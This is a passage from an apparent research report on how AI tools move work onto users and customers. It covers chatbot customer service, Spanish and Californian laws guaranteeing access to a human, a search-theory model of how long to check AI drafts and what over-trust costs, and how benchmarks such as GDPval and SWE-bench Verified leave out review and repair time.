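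Customers' use of AI suggests that many don't object to getting help from a machine. Of the customers in Gartner's survey who used generative AI, 58% had used it to complete a task for them, as had 74% of business customers. Gartner argues that many company chatbots can only answer questions, while customers want them to book an appointment or update an account. A chatbot that changes a customer's address leaves the customer less to do than one that explains which form to fill in.

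AI tools from outside the company can also move work onto customers. Someone who asks ChatGPT why their broadband is down has to describe the equipment, judge the answer and try the repair, steps a support agent might have guided them through. This may still be quicker than waiting on the phone. The provider has no record of the problem, so its figures leave out any time the customer saved or lost.

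Many companies have yet to show that automation pays, even by their own accounting. In a separate Gartner survey of 1,303 senior leaders in early 2026, only 24% of those who ran customer service had demonstrated positive financial returns across their uses of AI. The others may have saved money without being able to prove it.

### Laws that let customers reach a person

Spain and California have passed laws that limit how much of this work companies can leave to customers. Spain's Law 10/2025 covers basic services such as energy and transport, as well as large companies in other industries. It bars these companies from using automated systems as their only form of customer service (BOE, 2025). Customers must be able to ask for a person at any point in a chatbot conversation, and the company must answer 95% of such requests in under three minutes on average. A phone call doesn't count as answered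 unless the caller can explain the problem and ask for a human operator.

The law entered into force on December 28, 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Publication of the Customer Service Act* (2025). The law's preamble mentions six months for companies to adapt, but the software vendor LiveAgent's *Spain bans chatbot-only support, sets a 3-minute reply rule* gives the deadline as December 28, 2026. Financial and telecommunications companies follow their own sector's rules first.

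California's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), it applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During regular business hours, they must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer with a human agent within 15 minutes of a request, or schedule an appointment. They also may not present a chatbot as a person. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

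At the imaginary bank, a customer who gave up on the chatbot after five minutes, waited the full 15 minutes and then talked for ten would spend 30 minutes on the problem. With Spain's three-minute wait, the total would be 18 minutes. Both are longer than the 12 minutes a call took before the chatbot, but shorter than the hour some customers spent finding their own solution.

Each side in the California debate had its own interests. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* lists the Communications Workers of America, a union, as the bill's sponsor and a bankers' association among its opponents. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, warned that the requirements could raise costs, stress agents and make service worse. An agent with a queue of callers and a time limit might well hurry. In *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026),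 the Reason Foundation objected that an earlier five-minute limit was too rigid, and lawmakers later extended it to 15 minutes.

Other governments are considering similar rules. New York City has proposed requiring businesses to offer a simple way to reach a person, according to Davy's *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (2026).

These laws return some of the work to companies, which may raise prices to cover the cost. They show that lawmakers consider the problem serious, but not how much time customers were losing.

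### Measuring customers' time

Direct measures of customers' time are scarce, though companies could record part of it with the systems they already have. *Metrics definitions*, from the handbook of the software company GitLab, separates the time a customer waits from the time a request spends with a support agent. In its example, the customer waits 41 hours, but presumably spends most of that time doing something else. The figure also leaves out any time the customer spent looking for an answer before asking for help.

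Spain's law should produce some public data. Garrigues' *The new customer service law reshapes consumer protection* explains that companies must assess their service every year and publish the results with an independent audit. By early December 2026, the law had been in force for less than a year. The reports will be most useful if they include customers who gave up, as well as how quickly an agent answered customers who asked for one.

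Complaints could help identify the worst companies. An earlier version of California's bill would have required businesses to set up a process for complaints from customers who couldn't reach an agent, but the official summary of the final law doesn't mention one. Even with such a process, complaint figures would miss many bad experiences because so many people don't complain. The figures could also rise just because complaining had become easier.

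A company could get a clearer answer by running an experiment. It would randomly choose the days when the chatbot answers first and the days when customers go straight to an agent. If it assigned individual customers instead, the chatbot would also shorten the wait for the other group, because all customers share a queue, and the comparison would understate the chatbot's benefit. The company would also have to keep the same agents on duty throughout, or report how much of any change in waiting came from staffing.

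Researchers would then follow each customer for perhaps a month, across chat, phone and email, and add up the time spent in chats, queues and calls. They would survey a sample, including people who had stopped making contact, to ask whether the problem was solved and how long they had spent on it elsewhere. They would add agents' hours to the same total. If customers' times varied about as much as they do in the bank example, around 500 customers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-minute difference. Assigning whole days to each group would require more customers, because those who call on the same day face the same conditions.

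The researchers would need to report simple and complex requests separately. A chatbot could save two minutes for each of 90 people checking a balance but take 18 minutes longer for each of ten people disputing a charge. The average time would not change, although those ten customers would have spent three more hours in total.

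## Whether more accurate models need less checking

For a fixed task, it is largely true that better models move less work onto users, because they leave fewer mistakes to find and repair. A sensible person also spends less time checking as errors become rarer. But the share of errors that users miss may not fall for a long time, and people tend to give better models harder work, so the problem may not pass as some expect.

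### How long to check

Lijo works out the best checking time with a formula from search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. When someone searches steadily with no idea where the target is, the chance that they still haven't found it shrinks by the same proportion every minute. Lijo treats a defect in a draft as the target. If finding it takes *k* minutes on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

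1 − *e*^(−*V*/*k*)

With *k* at 5 minutes, someone who checks for five minutes finds 63% of defects. Ten minutes finds 86%, and fifteen finds 95%.

Suppose a share *q* of drafts contains a defect. Repairing one takes *R* minutes if the checker finds it, and an escaped defect costs *c* minutes downstream. In Lijo's example, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, or ten hours, so finding a defect saves 590 minutes. The chance of finding one in the first minute is about *q*/*k*, which makes that minute worth *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k*. It pays for itself only if the error rate is above

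*q*∗ = *k*/(*c* − *R*) = 5/590 ≈ 0.85%

Below this threshold, the cheapest choice is to use the draft unchecked. Above it, the checker should continue until another minute is no longer likely enough to find anything, which happens after

*V* = *k* ln(*q*/*q*∗)

minutes. The table applies the formula to a person who knows the true error rate. The last column includes checking, repair and the expected downstream cost, but not specifying or waiting.

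| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Escaped defects per 1,000 drafts | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 8.5 | 25.8 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 | 18.3 minutes |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 8.5 | 11.6 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5 | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.1% | None | 1 | 0.6 minutes |

### Faster before cleaner

Better models save time in this example, but only up to a limit. If a task takes *H* minutes by hand, and specifying it, waiting and checking together take *h* minutes, AI can make the person at most *H*/*h* times as fast. With GDPval's review times, that limit is 3.6. Suppose a brief takes 90 minutes by hand and five minutes to specify and wait for. With the checking times above, AI makes the work about five times as fast at a 10% error rate and 15 times as fast at 1%. Even a perfect model could make it at most 18 times as fast, because specifying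 the brief and waiting for it would still take five minutes.

As a model becomes more accurate, the number of defects that checking misses stays the same until the error rate falls below the threshold. At a 10% error rate, 12 minutes of checking finds about 92% of the defects. At 1%, it is worth checking for less than a minute, which finds only about 15% of them. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect, so the more accurate model only saves time.

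Each tenfold cut in the error rate saves the same 11.5 minutes of checking, as long as the rate stays above the threshold. If a missed defect wasted 10,000 minutes, about four working weeks, the threshold would be 0.05%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would then save as much checking as raising it from 90% to 99%, even though it adds less than one percentage point to a benchmark score.

### The cost of trusting a model too much

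So far the checker has known the true error rate. Suppose it is 10% but the checker believes it is 1%, and so stops after 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. With fewer repairs as well, the work appears to take about 12 minutes less per draft. But 8.5% of drafts now go out with a defect instead of 0.85%, which adds about 46 minutes of downstream cost per draft. The net loss is about 33.5 minutes. In general, someone who believes the error rate is *m* times lower than it is loses

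*k*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

minutes per draft, provided they still do some checking.

Trusting the model too little wastes much less time than trusting it too much. Someone who believes the error rate is 10% when it is 1% checks each draft for 12.3 minutes instead of 0.8, and loses about 7 minutes per draft overall.

Trust can also grow faster than accuracy. If the true error rate falls from 10% to 5% but the checker's estimate falls from 10% to 0.5%, they stop checking, and the total time per draft rises from 18 minutes to 30 even though the model has improved. Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, using a different mathematical model in which a worker divides limited time among projects. A more capable system can lower total output over some range if workers overrate the AI, while underrating it only slows the improvement.

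Lijo cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. Consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have checked little because a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

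### What it takes to stop checking

To stop checking safely, a user needs evidence from audits (thorough checks of a sample of drafts) that the error rate is below the threshold *q*∗ for this kind of task. If a share *q* of drafts is defective, the chance that *n* audited drafts are all clean is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than *q*∗, this chance must be at most 5% when *q* equals *q*∗, which requires about 3/*q*∗ clean audits. In Lijo's example, the exact number is 352.

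At half an hour each, 352 audits would take 176 hours. That could be worthwhile for a company that produces thousands of similar briefs, but not for someone who writes twenty a year. A good model can also fail the test by bad luck. One with an error rate of half the threshold has only a 22% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row, and one with an error rate of 0.1% has a 70% chance. If the audit finds one defect, the user needs to check about 560 drafts in total, and find no more defects, to reach the same confidence. A company that switches to a new model every few months might have to keep auditing, unless it assumes that the new model is at least as reliable as the old one.

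### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer. The drafts, written by Claude Haiku 5.5, gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, using filings too recent to be in the models' training data. Lijo planted a wrong figure in some drafts. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error it let through as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

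When the prompt gave the true error rate, Sonnet checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine lines. At a 2% error rate, it looked up nothing in three quarters of reviews, and at 10% and above it looked up all nine lines every time. The average number of lookups rose with the logarithm of the error rate, as the formula predicts, but individual reviews didn't follow this pattern.

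Lijo then had Sonnet review 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%, once with the correct rate in the prompt and once with a false rate of 3%. Given the false rate, Sonnet made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Based on the times given in the prompt, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of work downstream. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, Sonnet described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

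Skipping the check was correct by the prompt's arithmetic, since at a 3% error rate not checking loses an expected 18 minutes and a full check takes 27. The experiment therefore shows how badly a misstated error rate can mislead a reviewer that follows its instructions. It tested one model as the reviewer and no people, and the errors were planted. It also could not show whether the number of missed errors stays the same as drafts improve, because a full check of nine lines caught every planted error.

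The experiment also produced a case where checking was unnecessary. Haiku made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so its error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence if the briefs are treated as independent. Checking became worthwhile only at an error rate of 4.5%. In a comparison on 20 sets of filings, having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. The final briefs had no errors under either approach.

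### Assumptions that matter

The formula allows only one defect per draft, although real drafts often have several, and it assumes a particular detection curve. When Lijo tried curves of other shapes, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped defects changed as the model improved. The result about over-trust held up better. In all 12 comparisons, someone who trusted the model too much was at least as fast as someone who knew the true error rate, and let through at least as many defects.

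Another assumption is that defects stay equally easy to find as models improve. If better models mainly stop making obvious mistakes, the mistakes that remain will be harder to spot. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 3%, but finding a defect now takes 15 minutes on average instead of five. The threshold rises to 2.5%, and the best checking time is only two and a half minutes. Three times as many defects escape as at the 10% error rate, and the total time per draft barely changes, from 18.3 minutes to 17.8. People may also be worse at noticing errors when they are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on institutions that have to review AI output, cites research in which people disproportionately missed rare errors.

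The formula also requires the checker to know how much harm an escaped defect does and to care about that harm as much as their own time. Otherwise, a better model can make results worse even when workers judge its accuracy correctly, as Huang and colleagues show. For example, someone who gets 5% of tasks wrong by hand might refuse to use a model that gets 30% wrong, but start handing in its work unchecked once its error rate falls to 15%. The employer then receives three times as many mistakes as before, even though the model's error rate has halved.

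Paying people for accuracy becomes less effective as models improve, according to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). If a model is wrong 10% of the time, a careful checker can raise the share of correct results by at most ten percentage points. If the checker values the effort of checking a draft carefully at $1, the bonus for a correct result must be at least $10 to make that effort worthwhile. At a 1% error rate, it must be at least $100. An employer could avoid this by planting known errors and paying people to catch them.

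### Outputs that are easier to check

Making defects easier to find can reduce both checking time and the number of defects that escape. If sources, tests or a clearer layout halve the time needed to find a defect, from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold also halves, to 0.42%. At a 10% error rate, checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and half as many defects escape. A more accurate model alone would reduce only the checking time. At a 1% error rate, faster searching would slightly increase checking time, because each minute of checking would be more likely to find a defect.

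Some evidence from people supports this. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that cites its sources on reviews of default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers using the assistant spent over 25% less time on each legal requirement and were about 6% more accurate. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer display helped people find errors faster without making them much more accurate.

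An AI system can also help by showing which parts of its output need checking. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document work in financial firms. When the AI gave no indication of its confidence, reviewers had to check all of its output. When it cited sources and stated its confidence in each item, the share needing review fell to 49%, although accuracy did not improve. The error rate stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 tests. Having the AI check its own work lowered the share to 44%, but the error rate stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20 tests, and the system took more than twice as long to run as the plain version.

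These figures are shares of output, not hours, and nobody timed a human reviewer. Stated confidence also barely distinguished right claims from wrong ones in summaries of real filings. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that establishing whether a model's confidence is accurate takes more human-checked examples as errors become rarer. The number needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the error rate, so a model with one-tenth the error rate needs at least ten times as many. In the worst case, no amount of self-evaluation by the model can replace human-checked examples.

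### AI systems that check other AI systems

A separate AI reviewer could remove errors before a person sees the draft. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. By the study's corrected labels, 55 of the changes were wrong, though all had passed a standard set of tests. Even the best reviewer accepted 25 of the 55. If one change in six were wrong before review, 8.8% of the changes that reviewer accepted would still be wrong.

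In Lijo's example, that improvement would save a human checker about three minutes per change, for an AI review that costs around 12 cents. This is a good bargain, but most of the checking remains, and the errors the AI missed may also be harder for people to find. However, Shen and colleagues may understate how well the reviewers did, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test may have required something that wasn't in the original request.

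For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI for code review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. AI review may still have helped, since developers with the longest queues could be the most likely to use it. Among those asked how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, which are harder to check automatically than whether code runs.

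Someone still has to verify the AI checker, as Naito points out, but this needn't double the work, because a person can audit the combined output of the drafter and reviewer. The same rule of 3/*q*∗ clean audits applies to that output.

### Harder tasks and more output

As models improve, people give them larger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of how people use OpenAI's Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimated how long users' requests would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An AI model made the estimates, and the share would also rise if people made more requests, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

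Longer tasks can cancel an improvement in reliability. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step task fails 9.6% of the time. A model with a tenth of the errors per step fails at almost the same rate, 9.5%, on a hundred-step task. If each defect in the longer task also takes ten times as long to find and repair, and does ten times as much harm if missed, the best checking time rises from 12 minutes to two hours, which is the same time per step as before.

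*The Novelty Bottleneck* reaches the same conclusion from a broader model of human effort. In its simulations, a more capable agent cut human effort per decision by more than half, but total effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task. Routine tasks that software can check are an exception. Effort could also grow more slowly than the task if the model learned what the user wanted as it worked, because the user would have less left to specify.

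Harder work may also produce results that users can't judge. *Managing Verification Debt* points out that more capable models can help researchers check results, but may also lead them to work in fields they know less well. A biologist who uses AI to write an unfamiliar kind of statistical analysis may take much longer to find an error in it than in a summary of papers from her own field.

Total checking time also rises if the number of outputs grows faster than the time needed to check each one falls. Naito reports that patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If we assume that an office's reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling its capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years, while permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. This argument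 applies mainly to patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work. A hospital that uses AI to read its own patients' scans has more control over how many need checking.

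## How evaluations could count the moved work

Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks that a model gets right. This share affects how much checking and repair people have to do, but it doesn't show how long that work takes or who does it. Some newer benchmarks come closer to measuring this work by testing whether a maintainer or a client would accept the output. To count moved work, evaluators would also have to time the people who check and repair the output, and look for errors in the work those people hand over.

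### What a pass rate leaves out

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard coding benchmark, gives models real problems from open-source projects and runs automated tests on their solutions. In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI solutions, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human solutions that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers which solutions came from AI.

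The maintainers accepted 68% of the human solutions, so METR measured the AI solutions against that figure instead of 100%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's solutions, for example, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some of these didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer who saw only solutions that had passed the tests would have to review roughly two for every one worth merging.

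METR doesn't take this as a limit on what agents can do. A human developer would have received feedback and revised the code, but the agents had one attempt, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The newest models in the study date from late 2025. The problems were also small, and human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. The maintainers also recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves, two of the figures needed to calculate time saved.

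In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge the code. Maintainers write the grading criteria for problems in their own projects. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and the rest earn a weighted score. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, with 43% more blocking criteria and more weight on things the user didn't spell out. For example, a request might mention a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough agent would fix both. The benchmark therefore tests both whether users can specify less and whether maintainers would have less to repair.

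When Cognition launched the new version on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Opus had scored 54.6% on the previous version. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores are averages that include partial marks, not the share of solutions a maintainer would merge. Cognition reported a separate pass rate for the previous version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Because blocked solutions score zero, at least 49% of Fable's solutions must still have met every blocking criterion.

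*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and game development, that took professionals an average of 28.9 hours each. Graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark launched in October 2025. By July 2026 the figure was 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

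An acceptance rate counts a nearly finished design as a failure even if the client could fix it in an hour, and it leaves out the time needed to find out which work is acceptable. When someone redoes every failure from scratch, a 16.1% success rate saves time on average only if specifying and checking the work take less than 16.1% of the time the project takes by hand, or about 4.7 hours for the average project. The limit is probably lower for long projects, since agents are likely to fail more of them.

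These projects are also easier to specify than much real work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with other people, which left out the conversations in which clients work out what they want. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that high scores would not show that AI can do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

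### GDPval with the review included

GDPval is unusual because its creators timed the graders. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used these times to estimate how long an expert would need with AI. The expert reviews one draft and does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough, as in the formula given earlier for checking and redoing. For GPT-5, the expected time in minutes is

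4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360

The first two terms are the model's time and the expert's review. The third is the time spent redoing the 404-minute task for the 61% of drafts that graders didn't prefer to the expert's own work. Dividing 404 minutes by the 360-minute total gives the speedup of 1.12 times.

| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speedup counting only the model's time | Speedup with review and redoing |
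|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

Counting only the model's time reverses the ranking. GPT-4o looks more than three times as fast as GPT-5, but an expert who used GPT-4o this way would take longer than one working without AI.

The result for GPT-5 depends heavily on what happens to the other 61% of drafts. Lijo points out that redoing them all from scratch is the worst case. If they took no time to fix, only the model's time and the review time would remain, and the speedup would be 3.56 times, still far below the advertised hundredfold.

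Patwardhan and colleagues also had experts rate how bad GPT-5's losing drafts were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If only the bad and catastrophic drafts needed redoing, the expert would redo about 18% of all drafts instead of 61%, and the speedup would be about 2.2 times. This assumes the expert is willing to hand over acceptable but subpar work.

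The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out the review that a person's own work would usually get, which makes AI look worse. It also assumes that a second prompt is no more likely to succeed than the first, although an expert would learn from the failed draft. But it leaves out the time to write the prompt, and GDPval's prompts contain details that a real user would have to work out. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. The formula also assumes that experts find every problem when they review a draft.

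Timing experts while they use AI avoids some of these assumptions. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses recorded times for the 220 public GDPval tasks, with and without AI. The times with AI include setup, prompting, monitoring, waiting, review and correction. *Joules-to-GDP* uses them to study the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, but comparing the two sets would also give an estimate of net time saved. The comparison would still need an audit of the finished work, because an expert can save time by missing errors.

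### Time saved and escaped defects

Lijo proposes reporting two numbers together. One is the share of time saved:

1 − (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI)

A second measure is the change in escaped defects, which is the share of finished results with a defect when people use AI, minus the share when they don't. A defect is anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure or an invented citation. Auditors check the finished work from both groups without knowing which results involved AI.

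If AI saves time without adding defects, or adds defects without saving time, the two numbers are enough to judge it. Otherwise someone has to decide how many minutes a defect is worth. Lijo does not choose a value, because a wrong figure in a board memo matters more than a wrong colour on a slide, and instead calculates the value at which the decision changes:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ change in escaped defects

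If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per hundred tasks, it breaks even when each extra defect takes 18/0.03, or 600 minutes, to deal with. AI is worth using if a defect takes less than those ten hours. Health economists use a similar ratio to compare a treatment's extra cost with its extra benefit.

The experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on consultants shows how this works with real data. On the problem that GPT-4 handled badly, consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting saved 11.5 minutes, or about 30%, but gave 24.5 percentage points more wrong answers than those without AI. The break-even cost is

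11.5 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes

Redoing the task by hand takes nearly 38 minutes, which leaves about nine minutes to notice the mistake and undo anything based on it. That might be enough if a colleague catches the error the same afternoon, but not if a client has already acted on the advice. Consultants who had GPT-4 without the training finished 6.8 minutes faster than the control group but were wrong 13.9 percentage points more often, which gives almost the same break-even time per error, 49 minutes.

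On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants in the same research took 25% less time and produced better work, so there was no trade-off between speed and quality. An evaluator who averaged these results with those from tasks that did not suit GPT-4 could hide the harm AI did on the second kind.

### One row for each person

Lijo's share of time saved covers only the person doing the task. To find moved work, an evaluator could make a table with a row for each person affected and fill it in for work done with and without AI.

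In an invented example, a pull request adds a feature to a company's billing software. Without AI, the author spends 200 minutes on it, including changes the reviewer asks for. With AI, the author spends 120 minutes: 20 specifying, 10 waiting, 50 checking and 40 repairing. The reviewer takes longer because the change is bigger and the author explains it less well. A month later, a colleague who has to modify the code also takes longer to understand it.

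Suppose 4% of such changes have an escaped defect without AI and 7% with it. Each defect takes an engineer five hours to fix and takes up a combined 15 hours of customers' time. The table multiplies these hours by the chance of a defect to give an average per change.

| Person | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 200 | 120 | −80 |
| Reviewer | 30 | 50 | +20 |
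| Colleague who modifies the code later | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Engineer who fixes escaped defects | 12 | 21 | +9 |
| Customers affected by escaped defects | 36 | 63 | +27 |
| Everyone | 338 | 329 | −9 |

The author saves 80 minutes, or 40% of their time, but this adds 71 minutes of work for other people, so everyone together saves less than 3%. The company's staff save a combined 36 minutes, so a manager who left out the customers' row would think the tool saves four times as much time as it does. Deflection rates can mislead managers in the same way, because they leave out the time customers lose.

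The break-even point, measured in time lost per defect, changes too. Based on the author's time alone, it is 80/0.03 minutes, or about 44 hours. After adding the reviewer's and the later colleague's time, the saving falls to 45 minutes and the break-even point to 25 hours. If each defect lost people 30 hours, the tool would appear to save time based on the author's figures, even though it wasted time overall.

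The total counts a customer's minute and an engineer's minute equally, which not everyone would accept. Keeping the rows separate lets readers weigh each person's time differently. It also shows who could reduce the total time. In this example, the author might save the reviewer 20 minutes by spending 10 on a better explanation.

### Two other proposals

*ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) proposes a way to forecast the cost of software projects that use AI agents. It adds up the costs of running the model, human involvement and computing infrastructure. Human involvement consists of review and rework. For each task, the review cost is the number of reviews times their length times the reviewer's hourly pay, and the rework cost is the rejection rate times the hours needed per rejection times the same pay.

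For example, if a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends half an hour on each task, rejects 30% of outputs and needs an hour to deal with each rejection, the average human cost per task is $30 for review plus $18 for rejections, or $48. El-Ramly also defines four levels of oversight, from one review per feature to approval of every action the agent takes, and recommends higher levels for riskier work and less reliable agents. A manager could use this to compare a cheap model that needs frequent approval with an expensive one that needs less.

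ACEM is still a proposal, and El-Ramly has not tested it on real projects or estimated its constants. It has no separate cost for planning and no term for errors that reviewers miss. If the reviewer above spent only five minutes per task and rejected 5% of outputs, the human cost would fall to $8, but the project might be no cheaper once the missed errors surfaced.

El-Ramly cites evidence that review and rework deserve attention. Alaswad and colleagues studied 22 developers who completed 110 tasks with AI. A standard estimate of task size explained 72% of the variation in effort, and adding measures of how the developers worked with the AI raised this to 80%. Validating and correcting the output contributed most to the effort.

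In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that research on coding agents focuses too much on what agents can do alone. They propose four measures of how well an agent works with a person.

| Measure | What it compares | Human work it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | What the user meant and what the agent understood | Specifying |
| Steerability | What the agent does after the user intervenes and what the user wanted it to do | Oversight |
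| Verifiability | The user's verdict on the output and the correct verdict | Checking |
| Adaptability | The agent's performance before and after it gains experience | Specifying and repair in later sessions |

These measures could help explain why an agent takes up people's time, which a total in minutes cannot do. If checking takes too long, for instance, a developer needs to know whether the agent misunderstood the request or produced a correct change that is hard to read. But none of the four is measured in minutes, so an output could score perfectly on verifiability and still take three hours to verify.

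Verifiability can also look high when nobody checks. If an agent is right 95% of the time and the user approves everything, the user's verdicts are correct 95% of the time. Reporting the user's accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs would solve this, since the same user would score 100% on the right ones and 0% on the wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues consider the objection that researchers should improve models' capabilities first and leave these problems to product teams. They reply that optimizing agents to work alone will not produce good collaborators. Their example is ChatGPT, which was much better at conversation than GPT-3 because OpenAI used human preferences in training.

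### The cost of measuring people

Measuring people takes a lot of their time, and they have to be timed again for each new model. Building a benchmark also takes many hours, but the same benchmark can be reused for every model. For FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition had developers spend more than 40 hours on each task. At that rate, building a benchmark the size of the previous version, which had 150 tasks, would take over 6,000 hours.

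Some evaluators already pay for most of this. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine human comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Their software recorded how long grading took, at little extra cost. Other evaluators who use human graders could record this time too, and could plant a few known errors to see how many the graders catch.

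Wang and colleagues suggest two cheaper sources of data: simulated users and records of how people use real products. They acknowledge that simulated users tend to be too cooperative and too similar to one another. Usage records are plentiful. The code editor Cursor, for example, has analysed more than 400 million accept-or-reject decisions a day. But accepting a suggestion doesn't mean the user has judged it correct, and the programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* sometimes accepted code they intended to check later.

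A reasonable compromise is to run an automated benchmark on every model and, when a model scores much better than its predecessors, time people on a random sample of the benchmark's tasks. The sample would give a less precise estimate, but it would measure people's time, which is what matters to users.

### Judges who disagree

Human judges are inconsistent. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written code their own projects had already merged. A low score could therefore reflect strict or inconsistent judges as well as bad output.

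METR's method is a good partial answer. Mixing in unlabeled human work shows how often judges reject work that people have already accepted. It doesn't make individual verdicts reliable, so evaluators should also have several judges assess some of the same outputs and report how often the judges agree.

Graders can agree often by chance when nearly every project fails. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders of the Remote Labor Index agreed more than 94% of the time, but two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. If they passed 16.1% at random, they would agree 73% of the time, so 94% agreement at that pass rate would be much better evidence that graders were applying the same standard.

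### Errors that are hard to price

With a break-even cost, the evaluator doesn't have to put a price on errors, but the user still has to judge whether a typical defect costs more or less than that. This is hard to judge when a few errors cause most of the harm. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts on GDPval as catastrophic, meaning they could, for example, insult a customer or give a wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their speedup estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes.

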